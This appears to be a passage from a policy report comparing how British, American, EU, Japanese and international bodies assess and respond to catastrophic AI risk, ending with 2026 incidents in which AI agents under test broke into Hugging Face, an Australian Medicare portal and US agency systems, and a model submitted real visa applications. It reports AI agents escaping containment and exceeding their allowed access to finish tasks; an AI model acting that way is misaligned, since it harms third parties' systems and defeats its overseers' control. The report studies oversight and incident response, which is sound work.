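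As in Britain, treating AI as an amplifier of existing risks lets agencies add it to the emergencies they already plan for. The Federation of American Scientists takes a similar view in two 2026 publications. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* lists cyber operations, faked media and the spread of weapons of mass destruction among the existing risks that AI makes worse. *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk*, published in August, argues that AI changes "the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist".

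But RAND's researchers did not apply this reasoning to emergency planning. For every other threat they listed ways to improve response and recovery, but for AI they wrote that this was "not applicable" because the routes to disaster were too uncertain. If AI mostly worsens pandemics and infrastructure failures, the measures they listed for pandemics, such as faster development of medicines, should also help in a pandemic that AI has contributed to. Loss of control does need its own plans, but uncertainty about how an escape might begin is a poor reason to omit them.

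RAND's chapter is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers searched the literature before the UK founded its institute, AISI. Since then, AISI has measured how much AI helps novices with laboratory protocols and how far models can get in copying themselves, and AI agents have broken into real organisations' systems. This evidence does not establish how likely a catastrophe is, but it would no longer be fair to say that there is "little empirical evidence" of what models can do.

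### After the assessment

RAND recommended regular risk assessments, a coordinated federal research programme, and planning methods, such as scenarios and exercises, for risks that will stay uncertain. There is no clear public sign that Homeland Security has updated the assessment or added the catastrophe strategy to its plans.

FEMA began a national exercise in April 2026 to test whether federal, state and private bodies could coordinate a response. It is unclear whether the exercise was connected to the Act. Legis1, citing a Congressional Research Service analysis, also reports that the government has no formal system for tracking the lessons of such exercises.

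The Trump administration also started a separate project. The White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, an executive order of 18 March 2025, says that state and local governments, and even individuals, manage preparedness best. It also orders a National Risk Register, which BillTrack50's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* reports was due within 240 days, or by mid-November 2025. The register is meant to assess and quantify risks to critical infrastructure, according to *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness*, a summary by NACo, the association of American counties.

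It is unclear whether officials finished the register. If completed, it could be the closest American equivalent to the British one. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid would fit in it, but an engineered pandemic might not, since it would kill people without necessarily damaging infrastructure.

FEMA has faced questions about its own future. A council that Trump set up to review the agency approved its final report in May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, whose *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026) describes reforms proposed by members of Congress. In September, *Disaster Risk* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that FEMA had only partly followed good practice in its National Risk Index, which compares natural hazards across American communities. There is far more data on natural hazards than on AI risk, so an agency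 that finds natural hazards difficult to assess would need a lot of outside help with AI.

Some members of Congress want Homeland Security to have a bigger role. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill, introduced in July 2026, that would let the department order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm. The department would almost certainly need test results to make that judgement. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, a commentary published in October 2026, argued that the government must rebuild its expertise in AI.

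### The missing duty to share test results

RAND's chapter on AI cites no tests by the US AI institute because the institute signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024, only two months before the newsletter announced the assessment. The assessment has no public successor that could have used the institute's later findings.

The law does give the testers a role in the assessment. The Secretary must coordinate it with senior representatives of many officials, including the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, who heads NIST and is also CAISI's acting director. The others include the Treasury Secretary, the President's science adviser, the head of NASA, the director of the US Geological Survey, and the Secretary of Defense, whose department includes the NSA.

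Nor is Homeland Security cut off from testing altogether, since its cyber agency, CISA, helps to build the classified cyber benchmark.

The Act doesn't explicitly require any tester to hand over results. The Secretary must base the report on the agencies' "input and coordination", which implies that they will contribute something, but the Act doesn't specify what or when. Its only clear instruction to share information is that the Secretary must pass on to the other agencies what outside experts tell the department. The Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the work. Neither of the executive orders on AI that Trump signed in June and September 2026 requires testers to hand over results.

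If CAISI found next month that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, its staff would probably tell Homeland Security because the case was so serious. But nothing in the Act or the two orders requires them to, and the next report to Congress would be seven years away.

The annual threat assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence is a faster route, because the intelligence agencies could consider a new test result within a year. But their evidence is mostly about people who intend harm, so an AI system that escapes its developer is an awkward subject for them.

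The two assessments are not formally connected either. An earlier bill in Congress would have created an interagency committee on catastrophic risk, with the Director of National Intelligence represented on it. *Senate Report 117-254* says the committee would also have judged whether the government's plans to keep functioning were adequate for each risk. The final Act does not create this committee or list the intelligence director as a participant, although the Secretary may add other participants.

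There are sensible reasons not to send every test result to Homeland Security. Most results concern small differences between models, which don't belong in a report published once a decade. Some are classified, and RAND used only unclassified sources for the 2024 assessment, so a similar assessment could not include the NSA's findings even if the agency offered them.

A narrower rule would avoid both problems. CAISI and the NSA could notify the Secretary only when a result might change the estimate for one of the threats in the Act, and the department could put the findings it can't publish in a classified supplement. The Secretary could ask for this now and update the assessment well before 2033, because the ten-year interval is a maximum. But without new authority, the Secretary would depend on the other agencies' willingness to cooperate.

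## The European Union, Japan and the international network of institutes

The European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses, whereas AISI needs developers' consent to test their models, as does the NSA for its classified benchmark. The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office. By early December it had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies but had not announced an evaluation of any model under these powers.

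### What developers must assess and report

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model can qualify in two ways, according to *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe. The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, and the Commission can also designate a model. The second route matters because the amount of computing is easy to count but only a rough guide to danger, since a well-trained small model may be more capable than a large one.

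A systemic risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and be able to spread widely. It must also significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Many risks that fit this definition are not catastrophes. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples ranging from threats to fundamental rights to loss of control, cyber attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

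Developers of these models have four main duties under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*:

- They must evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks from developing the model as well as from its release and use.
- They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
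- They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyber attack.

The developer writes the first risk assessment, much as a British government department scores its own risks, and the AI Office then has to find any mistakes in it.

A developer can show that it meets these duties by following a code of practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires a developer to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The developer must also give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work. A company that signs the code must therefore decide who internally owns the risk of losing control of its model. The British government has not publicly said who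 owns that risk at the national level.

The EU AI Act may not require developers to report near misses. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report that incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. If operators caught an escaped agent before it did any damage, they might not have to tell anyone. Risk assessors would badly want to know about such near misses because there are so few actual disasters to learn from.

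### How the scientific panel can raise an alert

The EU has a published procedure for turning a scientist's warning into a formal request for government action, which neither AISI nor CAISI has. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who serve in a personal capacity. According to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, their main tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks and advising on how to classify and evaluate models.

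*Article 90*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk and should face the stricter duties. The alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires more than half of the panel's 60 members, or at least 31, to support an alert. The requirement prevents a few experts from starting an investigation because of a personal theory about a model. It could also delay a good warning. If five biologists on the panel noticed that a model gave dangerously useful advice about viruses, they would have to persuade at least 26 colleagues, many of them specialists in other fields.

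If the panel lacks the facts it needs to be sure, it can ask the Commission to order a company to answer questions, provided it gives good reasons and needs the information for its work. The panel can't issue such an order itself.

After an alert, the Commission may use its powers to look into the matter, but it doesn't have to. If it does, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission would face pressure to explain why it ignored 31 experts, but Article 90 sets no deadline for an answer, and the Act doesn't require the panel to publish its alerts.

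The panel has already influenced an investigation without using this procedure. After a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, it contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, reports that the companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment. They also had to say whether the EU was affected and how they had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert. An alert would have added little, since the AI Office already knew about the incidents.

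### When the Commission may demand information or test a model

The Commission's powers have different conditions, and it has so far used only the mildest publicly:

| Power | Condition | Announced use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | needed to check compliance, or requested by the panel with good reasons | more than 30 companies |
| Evaluate a model | information is insufficient to check compliance, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | none |
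| Request measures to reduce a risk | an evaluation has raised serious, substantiated concern | none |
| Request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model | "necessary and appropriate" | none |
| Order urgent interim measures | risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act | none |
| Fine a developer | a breach, after the developer has had a chance to respond | none |

The Commission may ask for the documents that developers must keep under the Act and any other information it needs to judge compliance. *Article 91* (European Commission edition) requires each request to state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

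*Article 92*, also from the European Commission's edition, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. The Office can do this if a company's answers don't settle whether the company is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the panel can prompt such an investigation but isn't required.

The European Commission could get more access to models than AISI, which often can't fine-tune the models it tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to all the access that the developer's own employees have. To keep the tests confidential, the Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers did.

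Under Article 93, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given it serious grounds for concern. It seems odd that the article attaches no such condition to a restriction or recall, which is a much heavier measure. The Commission would probably want an evaluation before a recall too, since the developer would likely challenge the decision in court.

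A developer can avoid a longer dispute by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This might be the most useful part of the article for a fast-moving risk, because a company that promised to disconnect its test computers from the internet could be legally bound to do so while it was still disputing whether it had broken the Act.

### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing

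Agents can break out while a developer is still testing them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic had raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers breakouts during testing.

The doubt arises because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. A developer could argue that an unreleased model falls under this exclusion and that the duties in Article 55 do not yet apply.

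There are two good replies to the developer's argument. Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's development, and that wording would have little purpose if the duties began only on release. The Commission's regulation of July 2026 also allows it to stop a developer from putting a model on the market, as an urgent interim measure. That suggests the Commission believes it can act before release, although it can't give itself powers that the Act doesn't contain. If the courts accepted the argument, the AI Office would have its strongest powers over models the public can already use and much weaker ones over models still inside the laboratory, and AISI, which has no legal powers, would sometimes see a dangerous model before the AI Office did.

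### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers began. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of systemic-risk models, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these developers had to answer extra questions about Article 55. He describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

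The Commission's tone sharpened after the summer's incidents. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and pointed out that the Commission could restrict or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

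The European Commission still intends to use its formal powers only when technical discussions with developers, its "first tool of choice", are not enough. This is sensible because engineers can often quickly settle questions that lawyers would dispute for months. This approach also means that the lack of a public evaluation is poor evidence that the AI Office is doing nothing.

Staffing is a more serious limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. Virkkunen had earlier given a figure of more than 40 in the AI safety unit, out of over 140 in the whole office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). By either figure, the unit is much smaller than AISI, which has more than 100 technical specialists. The unit also has legal work that AISI doesn't, including checking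 the paperwork of companies whose models pose little danger.

The Commission can hire outside experts to run evaluations. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is right in principle but could be hard to apply, because many of the people with the most experience testing frontier models gained it by working for the companies that make them. The AI Office has held a workshop on the problem, and the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results.

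### The separate track for disasters

European governments assess floods, pandemics and industrial accidents under a different law. The Union Civil Protection Mechanism lets a country that can't cope with a disaster ask others for rescue teams, aircraft and supplies. In return, member states send the Commission summaries of their national risk assessments every three years. On that schedule, the next summaries are due at the end of December 2026.

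The summaries go to the Commission's civil protection department, which is separate from the digital department that contains the AI Office. Its staff use them to compile an overview of the disasters that Europe faces and to decide what the shared reserves should contain. Governments must explain how they are preparing for major risks that could cross borders and, where appropriate, for risks that are unlikely but would do great harm. A country could use the provision on unlikely risks to report loss of control, even without a record of past cases.

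Developers of AI models send incident reports to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities, which under the AI Act are mainly market regulators. The scientific panel sends its alerts to the AI Office, which informs the AI Board when it takes measures against a developer. Articles 55 and 90 to 93 of the Act don't require anyone to pass findings to the officials who write national disaster assessments.

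Suppose an evaluation found that a model could disable the control systems of power stations. The AI Office could make the developer fix the model, and the AI Board would hear about it. An emergency planner in Portugal or Poland would learn of it only if a colleague at the national regulator or in Brussels told them. The finding would matter to the planner even if the developer fixed the model, because other companies' models might gain the same ability a few months later.

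Confidentiality is one obstacle to sharing more, because the Act protects trade secrets and other information that developers hand over. The AI Office can't simply forward a file, but it could send planners a summary without company names or technical details. It already does something similar for its Advisory Forum, a group with members from business and civil society. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office gave the forum a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Civil protection officials could use the same briefing.

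Governments have a better-developed source of advice on cyber risk than on the other risks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the digital department, and Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in spring 2026. An agency that sees both new models and ordinary cyber attacks can tell governments how one affects the other. The Act creates no such intermediary for biological risks or loss of control.

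### Japan's coordinating institute

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, three months after Britain founded its own. The institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry that also sets national examinations for IT engineers and advises companies on cyber security. Unlike the British institute's, its main task is to bring together people who already work on AI safety elsewhere in government.

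A council links Japan's institute to about ten ministries and offices, including the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency, the police, the National Security Secretariat, and the foreign, defence and science ministries. This gives the institute contacts that AISI had to build one partnership at a time. If the institute learned that criminals were using a model for fraud, it could raise the matter through the council with the police and the economy ministry together. The weakness of such a council is that each member can assume another will act.

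The institute has done less testing of its own than AISI. In September 2024 it published two guides, one on what to examine when evaluating an AI system and one on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Both help Japanese companies test their own products, but neither assesses how dangerous a particular frontier model is. For that, the government has relied more on joint work with other countries and on what developers and foreign institutes publish.

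In 2025 Japan also created an AI Strategic Headquarters, led by the Prime Minister, with every other minister as a member. The law that set it up is meant mainly to promote AI and contains no fines, though the government can investigate harmful uses and advise the companies involved. The headquarters prepares the national plan for AI, and the Cabinet approved the first one in December 2025. The Cabinet Office staffs the headquarters, and the institute gives it technical advice from outside.

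On paper, a serious warning can reach Japan's ministers in a few steps. The institute can inform its council, and the Cabinet Office can put the subject before the headquarters, which every minister attends. This arrangement is good for getting attention, but it doesn't settle which ministry would then write a worst-case scenario and prepare for it. The headquarters may not be eager to raise that question, since its main purpose is to speed up the use of AI.

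Canada put its institute inside the ministry for innovation and industry in November 2024. The National Research Council and academics funded through CIFAR, a research organisation, do much of the institute's research. Academics can publish freely and disagree with ministers, which is harder for staff at the British Prime Minister's office, but academics are also further from the people who run emergency exercises.

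### What the international network shares

Ten founding members set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office represents the EU. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The new name drops "safety", as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year, and describes the network's work more accurately, since its members mostly compare ways of testing.

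Two competent institutes can test the same model and get different results, because one may allow it more attempts, word the instructions differently or score its answers more strictly. Until the institutes know how much these choices matter, a government can't tell whether another country's alarming result is due to the model or the test.

In 2025, Singapore's institute led a joint test of two open-weight models, which any institute can run without asking a developer for access. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. They tested the models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Another AI model marked the answers, and people checked its marking.

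The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the gaps varied with the kind of harm. This matters even in countries where most people use English, because anyone can translate a request. If a model refused 95% of harmful requests in English and 85% in another language, someone who translated them into that language would get three times as many answers. An institute that tested only in English would underestimate the risk.

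The testers also found that the AI marker agreed with human markers more reliably in some languages than in others, so part of an apparent difference in results between two languages may come from the marking. They recommended clearer instructions for the human markers and translations that fit the local culture, since a literal translation can make a threatening request merely puzzling.

None of this measured a catastrophic risk directly. The test did not cover biological weapons, and the models were not at the frontier. It helps risk assessors indirectly, by identifying errors that could also affect tests for more serious risks. A later joint exercise applied the same approach to AI agents. Singapore led the part on data leaks and fraud, and AISI led the part on cyber attacks. The participants focused on problems with the tests rather than on ranking models.

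Members of the network can exchange methods and tools much more freely than their most important results. A developer that shows an unreleased model to one government has not agreed to show it to nine others, and intelligence about attackers is even harder to share. The network therefore can't replace access to new models.

### What governments without institutes can use

Most countries have no institute and no realistic prospect of testing a frontier model before release. For them, the *International AI Safety Report* is the most obvious starting point. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated experts to advise on it. The 2026 edition, published in February, reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well existing safeguards work. It does not recommend policies.

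A small resilience team could use it without running any tests. It defines loss of control in a way that officials can adapt for a scenario, and it explains which claims rest on experiments and which on argument. Its warning about the gap between test scores and practical usefulness would help officials question a company's claims. But it can't supply the national facts that make up half of a risk score, such as how many hospitals depend on one software supplier or how quickly they could return to paper records.

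Its other limit is that it comes out only once a year, so it can describe the science well and still miss the events a minister most wants to ask about. The 2026 edition was published before Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's practice network and before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

A separate UN panel now produces faster assessments. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 experts and Bengio as one of its two chairs. The panel released its first brief in September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) names three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The panel concluded that all three were present in the break-in.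 It didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable.

Those three conditions are useful to planners because different people can act on each. Developers have the most influence over a model's goals and abilities. Governments can do more about its surroundings, for example by requiring data centres to know who rents their computers and be able to cut a customer off.

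Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Finland and Norway have proposed a permanent international organisation to monitor AI safety, with the support of 20 other countries and the EU. The United States opposes international regulation of AI. Without its cooperation, the new body would depend on information that American developers chose to disclose, or that the AI Office could legally obtain and share.

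## Who was responsible when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Other cases soon came to light. In each case, government officials had to find out what had happened, judge how dangerous it was and decide who should act. Neither the British nor the American government had publicly given anyone responsibility for doing this.

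### Who found out first

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 9 and 13 July. The company counted more than 17,600 hacking actions by agents running on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible and called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

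Reuters' sources, cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), said that OpenAI noticed the attack only after the FBI had been alerted. The House Homeland Security Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing on 31 July, and cited a Reuters report that the company had missed the attack for a week. If that report is right, a government that relied on the developer to report the break-in would have learned of it a week late.

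On 19 June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI was the first to discover the breach, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

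| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | by 10 September | at least 29 |
| The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | by 19 September | 9 |

Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to tell his government, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). His complaint was reasonable, since OpenAI kept the discovery to itself for about a month, but the Australian government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay.

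American agencies were affected too. On 25 September, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure about the Census Bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Education Department. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. AISI's July test incident was similar.

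Developers often disclosed such cases weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. Some voluntary investigations followed. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that these gave developers concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. The UN's scientific panel published its view of the Hugging Face break-in in September, but neither the British nor the American government appears to have done so.

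### Britain's questions and plans

On 4 September the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. It asked what the Hugging Face break-in meant for Britain's approach to AI safety and which reporting requirements applied to such incidents. It also asked how far the government trusted developers' own tests and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The committee requested a reply by 18 September and intended to publish it. No reply appears to be public.

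Narayan addressed the Commons on 7 September, three days after the letter, and later recalled telling MPs that frontier AI agents were "increasingly able to act on their own". On 23 September he wrote to the chair of the business committee, who had asked about AI regulation, that the government was keeping every kind of intervention under consideration (Narayan, 2026). He did not explain in either statement which reporting rules applied in July.

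Narayan was more specific in his written statement of 12 October, which announced "the first steps" towards a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. Officials would need to establish quickly what had gone wrong, contain it and help the people affected. He also promised a specialist team or capability for major incidents. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), these steps are needed because such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

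The Cabinet Office is developing the plan with the NCSC, AISI and the culture department, a sensible group because together they cover attacks, models and telecoms. Narayan did not say which of them would take charge, and he did not mention the COBR Directorate, which runs the government's crisis response.

Narayan also said the government was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill's rules could help people identify and report near misses, and how organisations could learn from AI incidents. The Bill, then in the House of Lords, is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Ministers still had to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the companies that would have to do the reporting. In October, no operator or developer had a new duty to report near misses.

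The minister, Narayan, was less cautious about likelihood, warning that a major cyber attack on Britain like the Australian one was "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). If he meant within the next two years, his warning would correspond to a likelihood score of 5 in the National Risk Register. The impact might score much lower, because the Australian breach did little known harm. A department could work out the impact score, but the government hasn't said which one should.

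Parliament has begun to look into this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed possible questions for a hearing on 13 October, including whether companies would accept mandatory reporting of incidents such as deceptive behaviour, unauthorised replication and signs that human control was failing. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave evidence first, followed by the companies and then AISI with senior officials. According to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee has since opened an inquiry and will compare the protections proposed under the Bill with what it hears.

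### What the American agencies did

Congress asked for answers before the White House did. On 10 August Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their security lapses. Both companies replied, but neither gave enough information, according to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). By 11 September senators from both parties were also questioning OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). In a letter described in MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, a coalition of AI policy groups asked the administration for an independent investigation supported by outside auditors.

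The White House took a firmer line after the visa applications. On 9 October, almost three months after the attack on Hugging Face, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But Aydogan (2026) points out in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that it named no penalty or means of enforcement.

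The work is spread over several agencies:

| Body | Known public role |
|---|---|
| FBI | received word of the Hugging Face attack |
| CISA and the NSA | led voluntary security guidance for developers |
| NIST | published the guidance jointly with them |
| Director of National Intelligence | chairs the task force |
| Defense Department | its undersecretary for research, Emil Michael, is designing the reporting system |

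In their 16 October guidance, the agencies urged developers to strengthen the isolated environments where they test models, and recommended independent testing. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes the guidance as the federal government's most detailed advice on the subject. It is useful to developers that want to prevent another escape, but it doesn't tell a hospital whom to call if someone else's agent is in its computers.

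CISA helps civilian organisations protect their networks, so it would be the obvious agency to call, but the task force did not include it when Trump announced the group, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). The Defense Department has more money and technical staff, so putting Michael in charge of reporting may get the system built sooner. But news of an attack on a hospital might then go first to a department whose main job is military.

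None of these agencies appears to have published an estimate of how likely a more serious incident is, or how much harm one might do. The President's science advisers plan a report on AI risk, which is the closest thing to such an estimate now planned. It will cover cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology.

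The reporting rules were still unfinished at the end of November. Michael described progress on national standards at a meeting on 12 November. On 30 November, Campus Technology reported in *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) that the task force was still discussing how companies should share information. The same day, Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

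### Where responsibility was unclear

OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a "security vulnerability", and the agency's cyber team treated it as one, rightly checking that the flaw was real and working on a fix. But the email also contained evidence that an agent had broken into a government computer to complete a harmless research task. Australia's AI Safety Institute was the natural body to study the agent's behaviour, but it was among the last to hear about it.

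Experts disagree about which matters more, how the AI systems were contained or how they behaved. Thallam's *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (2026) attributes the escapes to failures of the test environments, which developers could have prevented by following cyber security standards that are years old. GovAI wants investigators to establish why the AI systems misbehaved. Thallam is probably right that better isolation would have stopped many of these incidents. The visa model could not have reached the State Department without an internet connection. But blocking the connection would not have changed the model's readiness to use a real form when the practice one failed, and that readiness matters once customers give the same model internet access. A cyber agency can deal with poor isolation, but somebody else has to be responsible for how the models behave.

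*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether the main American hacking statute makes a developer liable when its agent breaks into an outside system, and that existing law may offer no clear answer. Liability under hacking laws usually depends on intent, and OpenAI apparently didn't intend to attack anybody.

Britain's AISI could test agents well before the country had a plan for stopping them. Its staff can study why a model escapes, but they have no power to disconnect it from other people's servers. The NCSC is used to handling attacks, but there may be no human attacker behind an agent to arrest or deter. Narayan's October plan is meant to bring the two together. AISI's own incident complicates this, because the institute can hardly be the only judge of a failure in its own test.

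Governments' rights to be told about an incident also varied by jurisdiction. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face incident under EU rules, while officials in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, said it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports, according to GovAI. Australia learned about a breach of its own system when OpenAI chose to send an email. The White House's October demand requires developers to inform the US government, but nothing published commits the US to inform Britain or Australia. Britain's Bill might not help much either if it places the reporting duty on British operators, who may not know about a breach. Services Australia apparently didn't know about the break-in until OpenAI told it, so it could not have reported it before then.

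Secrecy also makes it harder to plan for known risks. In February 2026 ministers said that the unpublished AI risk register already contained scenarios for loss of control. Eight months later Narayan announced first steps towards a response plan. Perhaps an earlier plan exists and he couldn't mention it. If not, officials had recorded the danger without giving anyone the job of preparing for it. Local emergency planners and hospitals can't make up for that, because they can't read the scenarios. In the United States, the task force wants developers to warn it early about breaches and other problems, but it hasn't said what it will pass on to the organisations at risk.

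### What it would cost to assign responsibility

The simplest remedy is to name one lead department for serious incidents involving AI agents. A prime minister can do this in a written statement, as Keir Starmer did for severe space weather in 2025. The department would write the worst-case scenario, maintain the response plan and answer questions from committees. If one had been in place before the attack on Hugging Face, it would have been the obvious department to assess what the attack meant for Britain, though it probably would not have spotted the attack any sooner.

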